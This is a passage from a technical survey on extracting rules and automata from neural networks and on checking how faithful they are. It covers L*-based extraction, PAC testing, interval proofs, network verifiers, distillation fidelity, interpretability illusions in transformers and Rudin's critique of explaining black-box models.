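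The made-up network for even numbers of a's shows the second case. It starts at (0.60, 0.20), and an a takes it to (0.08, 0.92). Both points are in the single cell, but the automaton has moved from Even to Odd. Even is an accepting state and Odd is not, so the teacher only needs to check the empty string and "a". The network accepts the first and rejects the second, as the automaton does, so the error is in the partition. If the teacher splits the cell halfway between the two points on s₂, where they differ most, all the remaining transitions fit and the teacher accepts the automaton with two cells. The grid in the previous section had nine cells, of which the search visited three.

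Weiss and colleagues use a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest margin it can, to draw a curved boundary around the hidden state that has to be separated. Each such split adds exactly one cell, however many hidden units the network has. A partition this coarse might agree too soon with a very small automaton, so they also supply one accepted and one rejected string to check every time, and make the first split much finer. In their experiments, the first split is along ten coordinates at once.

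Every counterexample is confirmed by running the network, so L* adds a state only when the network's classifications require it. The extracted automaton can therefore never be more complicated than the language the network has learned, which a badly chosen grid does not guarantee. However, the partition and the automaton may agree while both differ from the network, so the final acceptance doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network.

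The method is often called pedagogical because L* uses only the network's answers. However, the teacher uses the hidden states to decide which strings to try, so the method as a whole is eclectic. Mayr goes further and classes it as "compositional", his term for methods that build rules from a network's hidden layers, and lists restrictions on architecture as a drawback. Weiss and colleagues describe it as easily applicable to any recurrent architecture. Both are right, since the method needs access to a hidden state but makes no assumptions about how that state works.

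### Small languages and large networks

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, two widely used kinds of recurrent network with gates that control what the hidden state keeps and discards. They trained a two-layer GRU with 100 hidden units on each of Tomita's seven grammars and extracted the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds.

They then generated random languages over three symbols, each requiring an automaton with ten states, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. For nine GRUs with 50, 100 or 500 hidden units, eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. Average fidelity was at least 99.8 per cent, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. The automata extracted from three LSTMs with 500 units had 9 or 10 states and matched the networks on only about 93 per cent of strings. Across all 54 networks trained on random languages, the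 method ended with an automaton for exactly the training language in 36 cases. In one case it stopped too early, returning a two-state automaton for a network whose language needed five states.

A grid with two intervals per unit did far worse on the ten-state networks. After 1,000 seconds it had not produced a complete automaton, and the unfinished ones often had more than 60,000 states. They covered almost none of the strings of 1,000 symbols, because nearly every one eventually reached a transition that the search hadn't filled in. On the strings they did cover, they were often over 99 per cent faithful. Weiss and colleagues suspect that this is because the grid had at least 2⁵⁰ cells, so every hidden state may have had a cell to itself.

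To test whether the partition was worth using, they compared it with random testing on a language of balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z. Random strings are nearly useless for checking deep nesting in this language. Of the 482 million possible strings of six symbols, only "((()))" has balanced brackets three deep. Each extraction had a time limit of 400 seconds.

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Fidelity on training strings | Deepest nesting learned |
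|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | partition | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | partition | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

The partition also gave shorter counterexamples, which matters because long ones often made the automaton grow very large without improving it much. For the LSTM, the partition led to "((()))" in about three seconds, while random testing took nearly four minutes to find a 24-symbol string that gave L* the same information. K-means, with up to 100 clusters, never produced an automaton that handled the brackets properly to any depth.

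### Faults that the test data missed

Some of the counterexamples were strings that the network misclassified. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on three other languages until the networks correctly classified every training string and all 2,000 test strings. Extraction still found strings that the networks wrongly accepted.

| Language | Training strings | Example wrongly accepted | Time to find it | Largest automaton reported |
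|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 25.net | 1.6 seconds | 134 states |
| Letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | 20,000 | aca11 | 85 seconds | 118 states |
| Lists in square brackets | 20,000 | [S, | 8.6 seconds | 441 states |

The times cover only the search for that counterexample. On the email network, random testing found no counterexample in 400 seconds, and k-means returned an automaton that rejected every input.

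In the digits example, L* took 9.5 seconds to propose an automaton for exactly the language that Weiss and colleagues had used for training. The automaton and the network both classified all 22,000 training and test strings correctly, so measuring fidelity on those strings would have given a perfect score. Only the search through the hidden states showed that the network also accepts "aca11", which has no digit above 1.

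The automaton that L* had reached when time ran out was more faithful, but its 118 states made it far less readable. The counterexamples, which are short, certain and easy to understand, were probably the most useful results for finding faults. The email network didn't yield a usable automaton. The 134-state automaton did little better than chance even on the training strings, and Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

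They report that such cases are "annoyingly frequent". Whenever a network had failed to learn its language properly, the method soon found several mistakes, built a large automaton and ran out of time. L* cannot handle noise, because even a few erratic answers can each add new states. Failure to finish is therefore a sign that the network has learned something complicated, but it doesn't show the reader what the network learned.

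### Random tests with a guarantee

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, kept the random strings and worked out what guarantee a passed test gives. Their method is fully pedagogical because it needs only the network's yes-or-no answers. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement ε and a risk δ. If the extraction ends successfully, the automaton disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of strings, unless an event with probability below δ has occurred.

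To achieve this, the i-th equivalence query uses a fresh sample of

r = (i ln 2 − ln δ) / ε

strings, rounded up. Suppose that the automaton really disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of strings. The chance that r random strings all miss the disagreement is below (1 − ε)^r, which is less than δ/2ⁱ for this r. Adding these chances over all the queries gives a total below δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first test needs 74 strings and the tenth needs 199.

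The guarantee is easy to obtain, but it covers only the distribution from which the test strings are drawn. Tomita's grammar 1 accepts hardly any long strings, so an automaton that rejects everything would almost certainly pass a test on random strings of 15 symbols. The guarantee would hold even though the automaton was useless. Weiss and colleagues' method can find a disagreement that random strings would almost never hit, but when it finds none, it can't estimate how many remain.

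L* may also never finish if no finite automaton matches the network. Mayr and Yovine therefore stop it when the automaton has too many states or the queries become too long. The last automaton has then failed its test, but Mayr shows that the result still says something. If it disagreed with the network on k of r strings, it can claim a larger tolerance,

ε* = (ln C(r, k) − ln δ) / (r − k)

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of r. Three disagreements in 199 strings would raise the tolerance from 5 to about 8.7 per cent.

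Mayr tried this on several LSTMs. One was wrong on 43 per cent of its test strings. Twenty extractions from it all reached the limit on states, yet the automata disagreed with the network on less than 5 per cent of strings. The automata therefore described the network rather than the task, as Rule A did in the clinic example. But the twenty extractions gave six different automata, and twenty from another network gave eleven, which had between 4 and 27 states. Each set of twenty came from a single network, so the variation came from the method, mostly from the random choice of counterexamples.

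Another LSTM had learned which sequences of actions are valid on a shopping website, and made one mistake in 16,000 test sequences. Mayr found that the network accepted a sequence in which a customer puts a product in the basket, empties the basket and then buys. Most of the extracted automata, including the one he presents, correctly rejected that sequence, so a reader who relied on them would have missed the network's fault.

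If the user already knows which fault to look for, it may be better to learn an automaton for that fault alone than for the whole network. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* learns an automaton only for the strings that the network accepts and a given requirement forbids. If this automaton accepts any string, the network certainly breaks the requirement. If it accepts none, the probability of a violation has a proven upper limit.

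### Networks that predict the next symbol

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting a string. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapted L* to extract probabilistic automata, in which each state has its own probabilities for the next symbol.

L* can't work unchanged on a network that outputs probabilities, because almost every string gives slightly different ones and would become a new state. Weiss and colleagues therefore treat two probabilities as equal if they differ by no more than a tolerance t. Two probabilities can both match a third without matching each other. With t = 0.1, for example, 0.38 matches both 0.30 and 0.46, but 0.30 doesn't match 0.46. The algorithm therefore splits its groups of strings until every pair in a group is within the tolerance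 and each symbol leads from a group to only one group. It compares the probability of the last symbol given the preceding ones, because the probability of a whole string shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. For equivalence queries, it samples strings from both the network and the automaton. The method is pedagogical because it never reads a hidden state.

The extracted automaton can depend heavily on the tolerance t. For one network with 20 symbols, t = 0.1 gave an automaton with a single state, whose most likely next symbol differed from the network's 37.6 per cent of the time. With 20 symbols, the probabilities average about 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.1 hides most of the differences between them. With t = 0.05, and without the usual cut-offs for unlikely strings, the automaton had 152 states and the error fell to 9.3 per cent.

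Weiss and colleagues compared their automata with n-grams, which are tables of how often each symbol follows each short sequence of symbols. The languages labelled "SPiCe" below come from a public competition in sequence prediction.

| Language | Symbols | Automaton's error | States | N-gram's error | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of Tomita's grammar 5 | 2 | 0.0% | 4 | 18.9% | 63 |
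| SPiCe 2 | 10 | 8.0% | 962 | 27.8% | 1,111 |
| SPiCe 4 | 33 | 30.1% | 4,999 | 9.9% | 186,601 |
| SPiCe 10 | 20 | 65.1% | 4,987 | 34.8% | 153,688 |

"Error" is the share of predictions where the description and the network disagree about the most likely next symbol. The automata had exactly the right structure for three small languages that require memory of the whole string, which n-grams lack. On six harder SPiCe languages, n-grams matched the networks better, and L* reached its limit of 5,000 strings in the table without passing an equivalence query. In these languages, the last few symbols evidently determine most of the next prediction. A person could not read a table with over 100,000 entries or an automaton with nearly 5,000 states.

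*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono et al., 2019) extracts a more general kind of weighted automaton, which can be in several states at once. Its method is closer to the 2018 one because it uses the hidden states to answer equivalence queries. It uses regression, which fits a smooth function to data, to build a simplified picture of the space of hidden states.

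Large alphabets are difficult for L* because every string in the upper part of the table needs one extension per symbol. If the inputs are measured quantities, the alphabet is infinite. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles networks with such inputs by learning from recorded runs instead of queries and using approximations that cover many possible inputs at once.

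### When no finite automaton is enough

A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it. Balanced brackets are not regular, because they can be nested to any depth. When Weiss and colleagues applied L* to their bracket networks, each automaton was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample added one more level. If the strings contain only brackets, an automaton for depths up to eight needs ten states, one for each depth from 0 to 8 and one for strings that can no longer be accepted, whatever follows. A person who sees several successive automata can guess the general rule, but L* would keep adding levels indefinitely.

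For the GRU, the series ended when the second-to-last counterexample turned out to be an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The next automaton no longer matched brackets to any depth. The network classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly, but it had learned peculiarities of those strings rather than the full rule.

A more powerful kind of description, such as a context-free grammar, can express the rule directly. The grammar can define a balanced string as either empty or a balanced string in brackets followed by another balanced string. In 2021, Yellin and Weiss published a method for obtaining such grammars from recurrent networks. In the same year, Barbot and colleagues adapted L* to visibly pushdown languages, in which every symbol has a fixed role as an opening bracket, a closing bracket or neither. Because the roles are fixed, a well-nested string can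 be drawn as a tree, with the contents of each pair of brackets on one branch and whatever follows on another, and L* can learn an automaton that reads these trees. Muškardin and Burgstaller (2025), in *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars*, use the same division of symbols to learn from a fixed set of labelled strings.

Barbot and colleagues' method searches a recurrent network's hidden states for counterexamples. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) replace this search with randomly sampled trees, using the same formula for sample size as Mayr and Yovine, so their version needs only yes-or-no answers from the network. They also point out that the original method never runs the network on strings with mismatched brackets and assumes that it would reject them. Given a network that accepts every string,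 the method would therefore return a grammar for well-nested strings only.

Da Silva and Yovine demonstrated the problem on a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. With the original way of answering membership queries, the learner produced exactly the right grammar, which has two rules. They then let the learner use the network's real answers on unbalanced strings. It made 12,001 of these queries, and the network accepted the string in 9,535 of them, some with too many opening brackets and some with too many closing ones. The learner chose these strings as it went along, so the figures don't show how often the network accepts unbalanced strings in general. But even one accepted unbalanced string proves that the two-rule grammar doesn't fully describe the network.

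## How can one tell whether the extracted rules match the network?

Finding one disagreement between a description and its network, as da Silva and Yovine did, is much easier than showing that none exists. A computer could run a network on all of the roughly one billion combinations of thirty yes/no inputs, but sixty inputs allow about 10¹⁸ combinations, and measured quantities allow infinitely many. Researchers therefore either prove from the weights that a rule holds for every input it covers, or compare the network and the description on a sample of inputs and estimate how often they differ.

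### Proving a rule with intervals

Validity interval analysis can prove a rule without running the network on any input. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun gives every unit an interval that must contain its activation. If a rule puts no condition on an input, that input gets the whole range from 0 to 1. The analysis then tightens the intervals in two phases.

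The forward phase computes the smallest and largest total that a unit could receive, given the intervals of the units below it, and removes any part of the unit's own interval that those totals can't produce. The backward phase starts from the units above and removes values below them that would push a total outside its permitted range. Both phases use linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum whose variables must satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The S-shaped activation curve isn't linear, so Thrun first converts each interval of activations into the matching interval of totals, which is possible for any curve that always rises. The two phases repeat through all the layers, and the intervals converge because they can only shrink or stay the same.

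To prove a rule of the form "IF the inputs lie in these ranges THEN yes", Thrun assumes the opposite, that the output is at or below the threshold for "yes". If the analysis then finds a contradiction, such as an empty interval, no input in those ranges can produce a "no", so the rule holds.

Craven's five-input unit (weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, bias −9) outputs "yes" when its weighted inputs plus the bias total more than zero. The table shows the steps of the analysis for a true rule and a false one.

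| Step | IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5 THEN yes | IF x1 AND x2 THEN yes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x5 = 0 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 |
| Inputs between 0 and 1 | x3, x4 | x3, x4, x5 |
| Opposite conclusion | total is 0 or less | total is 0 or less |
| Totals the inputs allow | 1 to 5 | −3 to 5 |
| Totals that remain | none | −3 to 0 |
| Result | proved | not proved |

For the false rule, the backward phase also identifies the exception. With x1 and x2 fixed at 1, the total is 1 + 4x3 − 4x5, which can be zero or less only if x5 exceeds x3 by at least 0.25. So x5 must be at least 0.25 and x3 at most 0.75. Since these inputs can only be 0 or 1, the exception is x5 = 1 and x3 = 0. In a larger network, a failed proof is less informative, because the rule may be false or the intervals may just be too loose.

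### True rules that the analysis misses

The analysis is loose because it treats each layer of weights separately. At the output layer, it lets each hidden unit take any value in its interval, in any combination with the others, including combinations that no input could produce. Since these possibilities include everything the network can really do, any contradiction the analysis finds is genuine and any rule it proves is true. But the impossible combinations can make it miss a contradiction and so fail to prove a true rule.

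Consider a made-up network with two inputs, x1 and x2, that range from 0 to 1. Hidden units A and B are duplicates, both with a total of 4x1 − 2, and C and D are duplicates with a total of 4x2 − 2. The output unit's total is

6A − 6B + 6C − 6D + 1

Since A always equals B and C always equals D, this total is always 1, and the network answers "yes" to everything. The analysis can't prove this because each hidden unit's interval runs from 0.12 to 0.88, and the output layer's inequalities allow A and C to be 0.12 while B and D are 0.88, which would give a total of −8.1. Assuming a "no" doesn't narrow any interval either, because the other three units can compensate for any value of A.

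If the network had only A and B, repeated tightening would succeed. A total of zero or less would require B to exceed A by at least 1/6, so A couldn't be near the top of its interval, nor B near the bottom of its own. Those limits restrict x1, which both units share, and the restricted x1 in turn narrows both intervals. In the third round, the intervals become too narrow for B to exceed A by 1/6.

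Thrun calls the layer-by-layer approach too conservative. An optimiser that handled several layers at once could find more rules, but he warns that an efficient one might return rules that don't describe the network accurately. For instance, it might miss an input on which a rule fails.

### Rules for a robot arm

The analysis checks rules but doesn't generate them. In his experiments, Thrun started with a rule covering a single random input, which is trivially valid, and gradually widened its ranges for as long as he could still prove the rule. Another of his procedures starts with the most general rules, such as "everything is safe", and splits any rule it can't prove into smaller cases. He also suggested checking rules produced by a decision tree learner.

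His network had 13 units and had learned from 8,192 examples to predict the position of the tip of a robot arm from the angles of the arm's joints. Some combinations of angles would drive the arm into the table on which it stood, so the rules had to separate safe combinations from unsafe ones. One rule was surprisingly general:

IF joint 2 is at 90.5° or less AND joint 3 is at 27.3° or less THEN safe

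It covers 17.1 per cent of all combinations. The arm has five joints, each with an upper and a lower limit, and the method had removed eight of the ten limits.

Thrun writes that as few as 11 rules, on average, cover more than half of the input space. His own table gives a slower start, and the two don't fit together if they count the same rules:

| Rules extracted | Share of input space covered |
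|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

By either measure, the first part of the space is easy to cover and the rest is very hard. Rules that start far from the boundary between safe and unsafe can grow large, while rules that start close to it stay small. Each rule is a box with straight sides and the boundary is curved, so no finite number of boxes will fill the space. After 10,000 rules, 15.6 per cent of it was still uncovered. The rules make no prediction there, whereas a tree with 84 per cent fidelity would make wrong predictions for the remaining 16 per cent. But 10,000 rules are too many for anyone to read, even though the network they describe is tiny.

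### Thrun's case against reading single units

Thrun developed the analysis for networks with distributed representations, where he objected to translating units one by one. Towell and Shavlik had built networks whose units have clear meanings, but Thrun argued that requiring this for rule extraction would exclude most existing networks, whose builders had hardly considered the matter. He argued that it would also discourage distributed representations, which researchers had often credited with helping networks to generalise.

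He adds that approximate methods may accumulate errors in deep networks. If each layer's rules are right 99 per cent of the time, and mistakes are independent and never cancel out, the combined rules for ten layers would be right only about 90 per cent of the time. Validity interval analysis also uses every weight, but it never replaces a hidden unit with a rule, so it avoids these accumulated errors and doesn't need the unit to have an interpretable meaning.

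Thrun's method requires many runs of linear programming and may leave much of the input space uncovered. He doubted that compact, accurate rules would exist for every network. "Neural networks are their own best description", he wrote, and rules might be the wrong language for describing a complex network.

### Network verifiers today

Programs called network verifiers now do the same job on far larger networks. The user specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and the verifier proves the condition, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. An extracted if-then rule has this form, so a verifier could check one directly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best programs pass linear bounds through the network and split the problem into cases where the bounds are too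 loose. One set of tests uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, which originally took from seconds to days to check. The competition allows about two minutes. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but the properties tested concern only small changes to particular images. The vision transformers have only two or three layers. Even on classifiers trained to make such proofs easier, the winning program failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each. Verifiers also have bugs, and eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

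These methods cannot yet handle large language models. According to *BEAVER* (2025), researchers generally consider sound verification infeasible at that scale. Its own, narrower method computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to a single given prompt has a required property. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead uses formal language theory to try to establish which kinds of automaton correspond to which kinds of transformer.

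### What a sample of inputs can show

When a proof is out of reach, the remaining option is to run the network and the description on the same inputs and count disagreements. If they really disagree on a share p of all inputs, the chance that n independent inputs reveal no disagreement is, as in Mayr and Yovine's guarantee for automata,

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

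p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the rules and the network agree on all 10,000 test inputs, their true rate of disagreement is below about 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This confidence level means that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one such test in twenty would find no disagreement. The bound holds for a network of any size because its calculation doesn't depend on the network's internals.

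The bound gives little assurance about rare behaviour. The next table gives the chance that 10,000 tests all miss a disagreement of a given frequency, and the number of tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

| How often the two disagree | Chance that 10,000 tests miss it | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 1,000 | 0.005% | about 3,000 |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 37% | about 30,000 |
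| 1 input in 1,000,000 | 99% | about 3,000,000 |

A network that handles a million cases a day would receive a one-in-a-million input about once a day. If the network responds dangerously to that input, extracted rules that matched the network on all 10,000 inputs tested will almost certainly omit the dangerous response.

If the test finds disagreements, the measured fidelity f has a margin of error of about 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n). With 94 per cent agreement on 300 inputs, which is close to TREPAN's result on the heart patients, the margin is 2.7 percentage points. With 10,000 inputs it falls to about half a point. On the small datasets of the 1990s, a difference between extraction methods therefore means little unless it is several points.

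The calculation assumes that the test inputs were not used to build the description, which is easy to arrange. It also assumes that inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test inputs, which is often false. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the bound rises from 0.03 per cent to at most 0.3 per cent. If the network receives inputs that could never have appeared in the test, there is no bound.

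### Students that do not match their teachers

Results from knowledge distillation suggest that a tree can match a network badly for reasons other than the usual explanation, that no small tree could do better. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, much as TREPAN's trees learn to reproduce those of a network. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave some students exactly the same architecture as their teachers, so a student with its teacher's weights would be a perfect copy.

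Stanton and colleagues tested this on an easy task, recognising handwritten digits. Because they had trained the teacher, a small network, on only 200 examples, it was right about 84 to 86 per cent of the time. With enough images labelled by the teacher, the student agreed with it on more than 99 per cent of test images, so it must have copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

Stanton and colleagues next used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A 56-layer student and a teacher with the same architecture agreed on fewer than 80 per cent of test images, even when the student trained on both real and synthetic images. When the student had few images to learn from, it was more accurate than its teacher, and its accuracy fell as its fidelity rose. Towell and Shavlik's rules had also outperformed their networks partly because they did not copy them exactly. When the teacher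 was an ensemble of five networks, the best of many ways of varying the training images raised agreement to 86 per cent. Stanton and colleagues also found low fidelity on a larger image dataset and on film reviews.

Agreement of 80 or 86 per cent may also be weaker evidence of copying than it seems. Two models that are right 75 and 95 per cent of the time must agree on at least 70 per cent of cases, even if they were built independently. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained further students on a different teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Rule extraction could use the same control, with a tree learned from the true labels or from another network's answers as the baseline. Only fidelity above that baseline is evidence that the extracted tree has captured something particular to this network.

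Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause. More varied training images helped only a little, and random noise or unrelated images made the results worse, as unrealistic inputs had for TREPAN. The main problem was that students often failed to match the teacher even on the images they had trained on. In a simpler experiment with 20-layer networks, agreement on the training images was 79 per cent after the standard 300 passes through the data and only 83 per cent after 5,000. They then started the student part of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights. Starting a quarter of the way made no real difference, but starting three eighths of the way raised agreement to nearly 100 per cent. The teacher's own weights were a perfect solution, but ordinary training didn't find it unless it started nearby.

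TREPAN grows its trees by greedy search, so it may not fail in this particular way. But the experiments show that an extraction algorithm can fail to reproduce a network even when its description language is rich enough to express that network exactly. They also undermine the common practice of accepting a copy as faithful because it performs well.

Later studies largely support this. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that fidelity always fell short of 100 per cent, but on small datasets, students that matched their teachers more closely gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured fidelity in language models by how similar the student's written responses were to the teacher's. Distillation raised fidelity compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the correlation between a student's fidelity and its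 performance was weak and not statistically significant.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

Stanton and colleagues' student networks differed from their teachers on ordinary test data, where anyone who measures fidelity will notice. A description that matches the network on test data but not on other data is a worse problem. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found this problem in transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

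A transformer reads a sequence with the help of attention. At each position it computes a vector called a query, compares it with a vector called a key at each earlier position, and takes in information mainly from the positions whose keys match best. Researchers who want to know what a transformer attends to often simplify these vectors first. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified vectors back into the network and checked whether it still gave the same answers. They tried three simplifications:

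- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most.
- Clustering replaces every query and key with the centre of its cluster. Friedman and colleagues point out that this continues the practice of clustering hidden states to extract rules from recurrent networks.
- One-hot attention makes each position attend only to its single best match.

Researchers trained small two-layer transformers on balanced brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep, and had them predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. They then compared the original and simplified networks on sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing, sequences with new patterns, and sequences with deeper nesting.

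On familiar patterns, networks whose queries and keys were reduced to four dimensions gave the same prediction as the originals almost 100 per cent of the time. On new patterns, the originals still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified networks often disagreed with them. Somebody who trusted the simplified version would have wrongly concluded that the original couldn't handle new patterns. Simplifying the networks with one-hot attention produced the opposite error. The simplified network matched the original except on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified one did slightly better. Readers therefore can't correct for the error by assuming that simplification always makes a network look worse, or always better.

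These transformers use the nesting depth at each position to match a closing bracket. The mismatch arises partly because the simplified vectors preserved only a coarse version of depth, including whether it was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the network needed for harder cases. With eight dimensions, the simplified network made the same kind of mistake as the original at shallow depths, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. Their mistakes diverged beyond depth ten, so an account that correctly explains the known errors may still fail to predict new ones.

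Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time (one of several attention mechanisms that work side by side in a layer). The simplified and original networks agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had never seen. The gap was widest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Among cases that the original got right, simplifying one head that seemed to copy such words reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as low as 61 per cent on the new languages. But Java functions with deeper nesting produced no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code also helps to predict a bracket.

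Fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of these gaps, but not necessarily all of them. Methods that keep the largest variations tend to drop features that vary little, even though such features can matter a lot. The evidence comes from small networks with only one component simplified at a time. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit of components at once might do more damage.

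These results show that a single fidelity score is not enough to evaluate extracted rules. Fidelity on familiar data can't distinguish between rival mechanisms, as in the clinic example, but scores on several deliberately different distributions at least sometimes can. Friedman and colleagues could build such tests because they knew which rule the brackets obey. With ordinary text, it is much less clear which unfamiliar inputs to try.

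### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against extracting descriptions from black boxes used for decisions about matters such as parole or medical treatment. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes. If a readable model agreed with the black box on everything, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. If it agrees on only 90 per cent of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Users don't know which tenth, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. Anyone looking for a fault also has to check two models instead of one.

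Rudin also argues that two models can agree almost perfectly and still compute their answers differently. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history and don't explicitly use race. In American data, race is correlated with both, so a rule that uses race can reproduce many of the predictions while giving a false account of how the model made them. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling models fitted to another model's predictions "summaries of predictions"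 rather than explanations.

She would rather build a readable model from the start, and disputes the common belief that this makes the model less accurate. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She says complicated models often have no real advantage on tables of meaningful features like these. Her claim about images is weaker, but she thinks some kinds of readability are possible there without losing accuracy.

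### The reply from someone who studies networks

Rudin's argument is strongest when people can choose which model to use. If three rules predict arrests as well as a black box, a court has little reason to buy the black box and a set of rules that approximates it. But both halves of the dilemma are much weaker when a researcher extracts rules to study a network.

Perfect fidelity would make the network unnecessary for prediction, which researchers would consider a success. When Lu and colleagues extracted four rules equivalent to the hidden definition of Group A, those rules could have replaced the network. Rudin says that in such a case the original model would itself be interpretable, but this confuses what a model computes with how it is written down. The four rules and the network gave the same answers, yet nobody could have read the rules directly from the weights. Lu and colleagues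 also needed the network to find the rules. Rudin partly allows for this, since she accepts that black boxes can be useful in discovering knowledge, though not generally as its final product.

A description that is wrong about a tenth of cases is a serious problem for a prisoner, who has one case and can't tell whether it belongs to that tenth. It is less serious for a researcher, who can treat an extracted rule as a hypothesis, work out where it predicts something unexpected, and test the network there. Some results of extraction also don't depend on an overall fidelity score. Each of Thrun's rules is proved for the region it covers, regardless of what the network does in regions without rules. Weiss and colleagues' network wrongly accepts "aca11", which is true even though they never obtained a readable automaton that included the string.

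Sometimes there is also no interpretable model to switch to. Rudin proposes a ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions, but only where an interpretable model performs equally well. As of 2018, she had found no high-stakes application that needed a black box in her work, which was mostly in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Her experience doesn't show whether an interpretable model could replace a language model, and an auditor who has to examine a network already in use can't do so by recommending a different one.

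Her warning about how an answer is reached applies to researchers as much as to courts. If the network doesn't receive race as an input, a rule about race can only describe the people in the data. If it does, the researcher can change race, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the answer changes. Comparing predictions on real records can't show this. But changing race alone may create combinations that never occur, and the network's answers to those may be as meaningless as the answers to many of TREPAN's artificial telephone records. Reading the weights avoids artificial inputs but can leave out something that matters, as happened with Friedman and colleagues' bracket networks. Without evidence from one of these methods, a set of rules with a high fidelity score should be called a "summary of predictions".

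## Why does extraction become harder as networks grow?

A network can grow by gaining inputs, units within a layer, or whole layers, and each kind of growth makes extraction harder in a different way. The extracted rule set can also grow, sometimes much faster than the network, which is a separate problem from search time. SUBSET's search slows down as a unit gains links, but even an instant search could return far too many rules to read.

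### Rewriting a network as a tree

Most of the networks described so far pass each unit's total through an S-shaped curve. Modern networks often use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is on when its total is positive and outputs that total unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, a fact that Wurm (2025) uses in several proofs in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*. A decision tree can therefore reproduce the network exactly. The tree tests whether each unit is on, and each leaf contains a formula for the output.

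A made-up network with two inputs, x and y, is small enough to rewrite by hand. Its three hidden units are

A = ReLU(x − 1), B = ReLU(y − 1), C = ReLU(3 − x − y)

and it answers "yes" if A + B − C is above zero.

| A | B | C | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 2x + 2y − 5 | yes if x + y > 2.5 |
| on | on | off | x + y − 2 | yes |
| on | off | on | 2x + y − 4 | yes if 2x + y > 4 |
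| on | off | off | x − 1 | yes |
| off | on | on | x + 2y − 4 | yes if x + 2y > 4 |
| off | on | off | y − 1 | yes |
| off | off | on | x + y − 3 | no |

Three units allow eight on-off combinations, but the three can't all be off. If A and B are off, neither x nor y is above 1, so their sum can't reach 3 and C must be on. The tree therefore has seven leaves. In three of them the answer still depends on the formula, so a tree that gives only "yes" or "no" needs one more question in each, for a total of ten leaves.

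For a single hidden layer with h units and d inputs, the number of leaves with a formula is at most

C(h, 0) + C(h, 1) + … + C(h, d)

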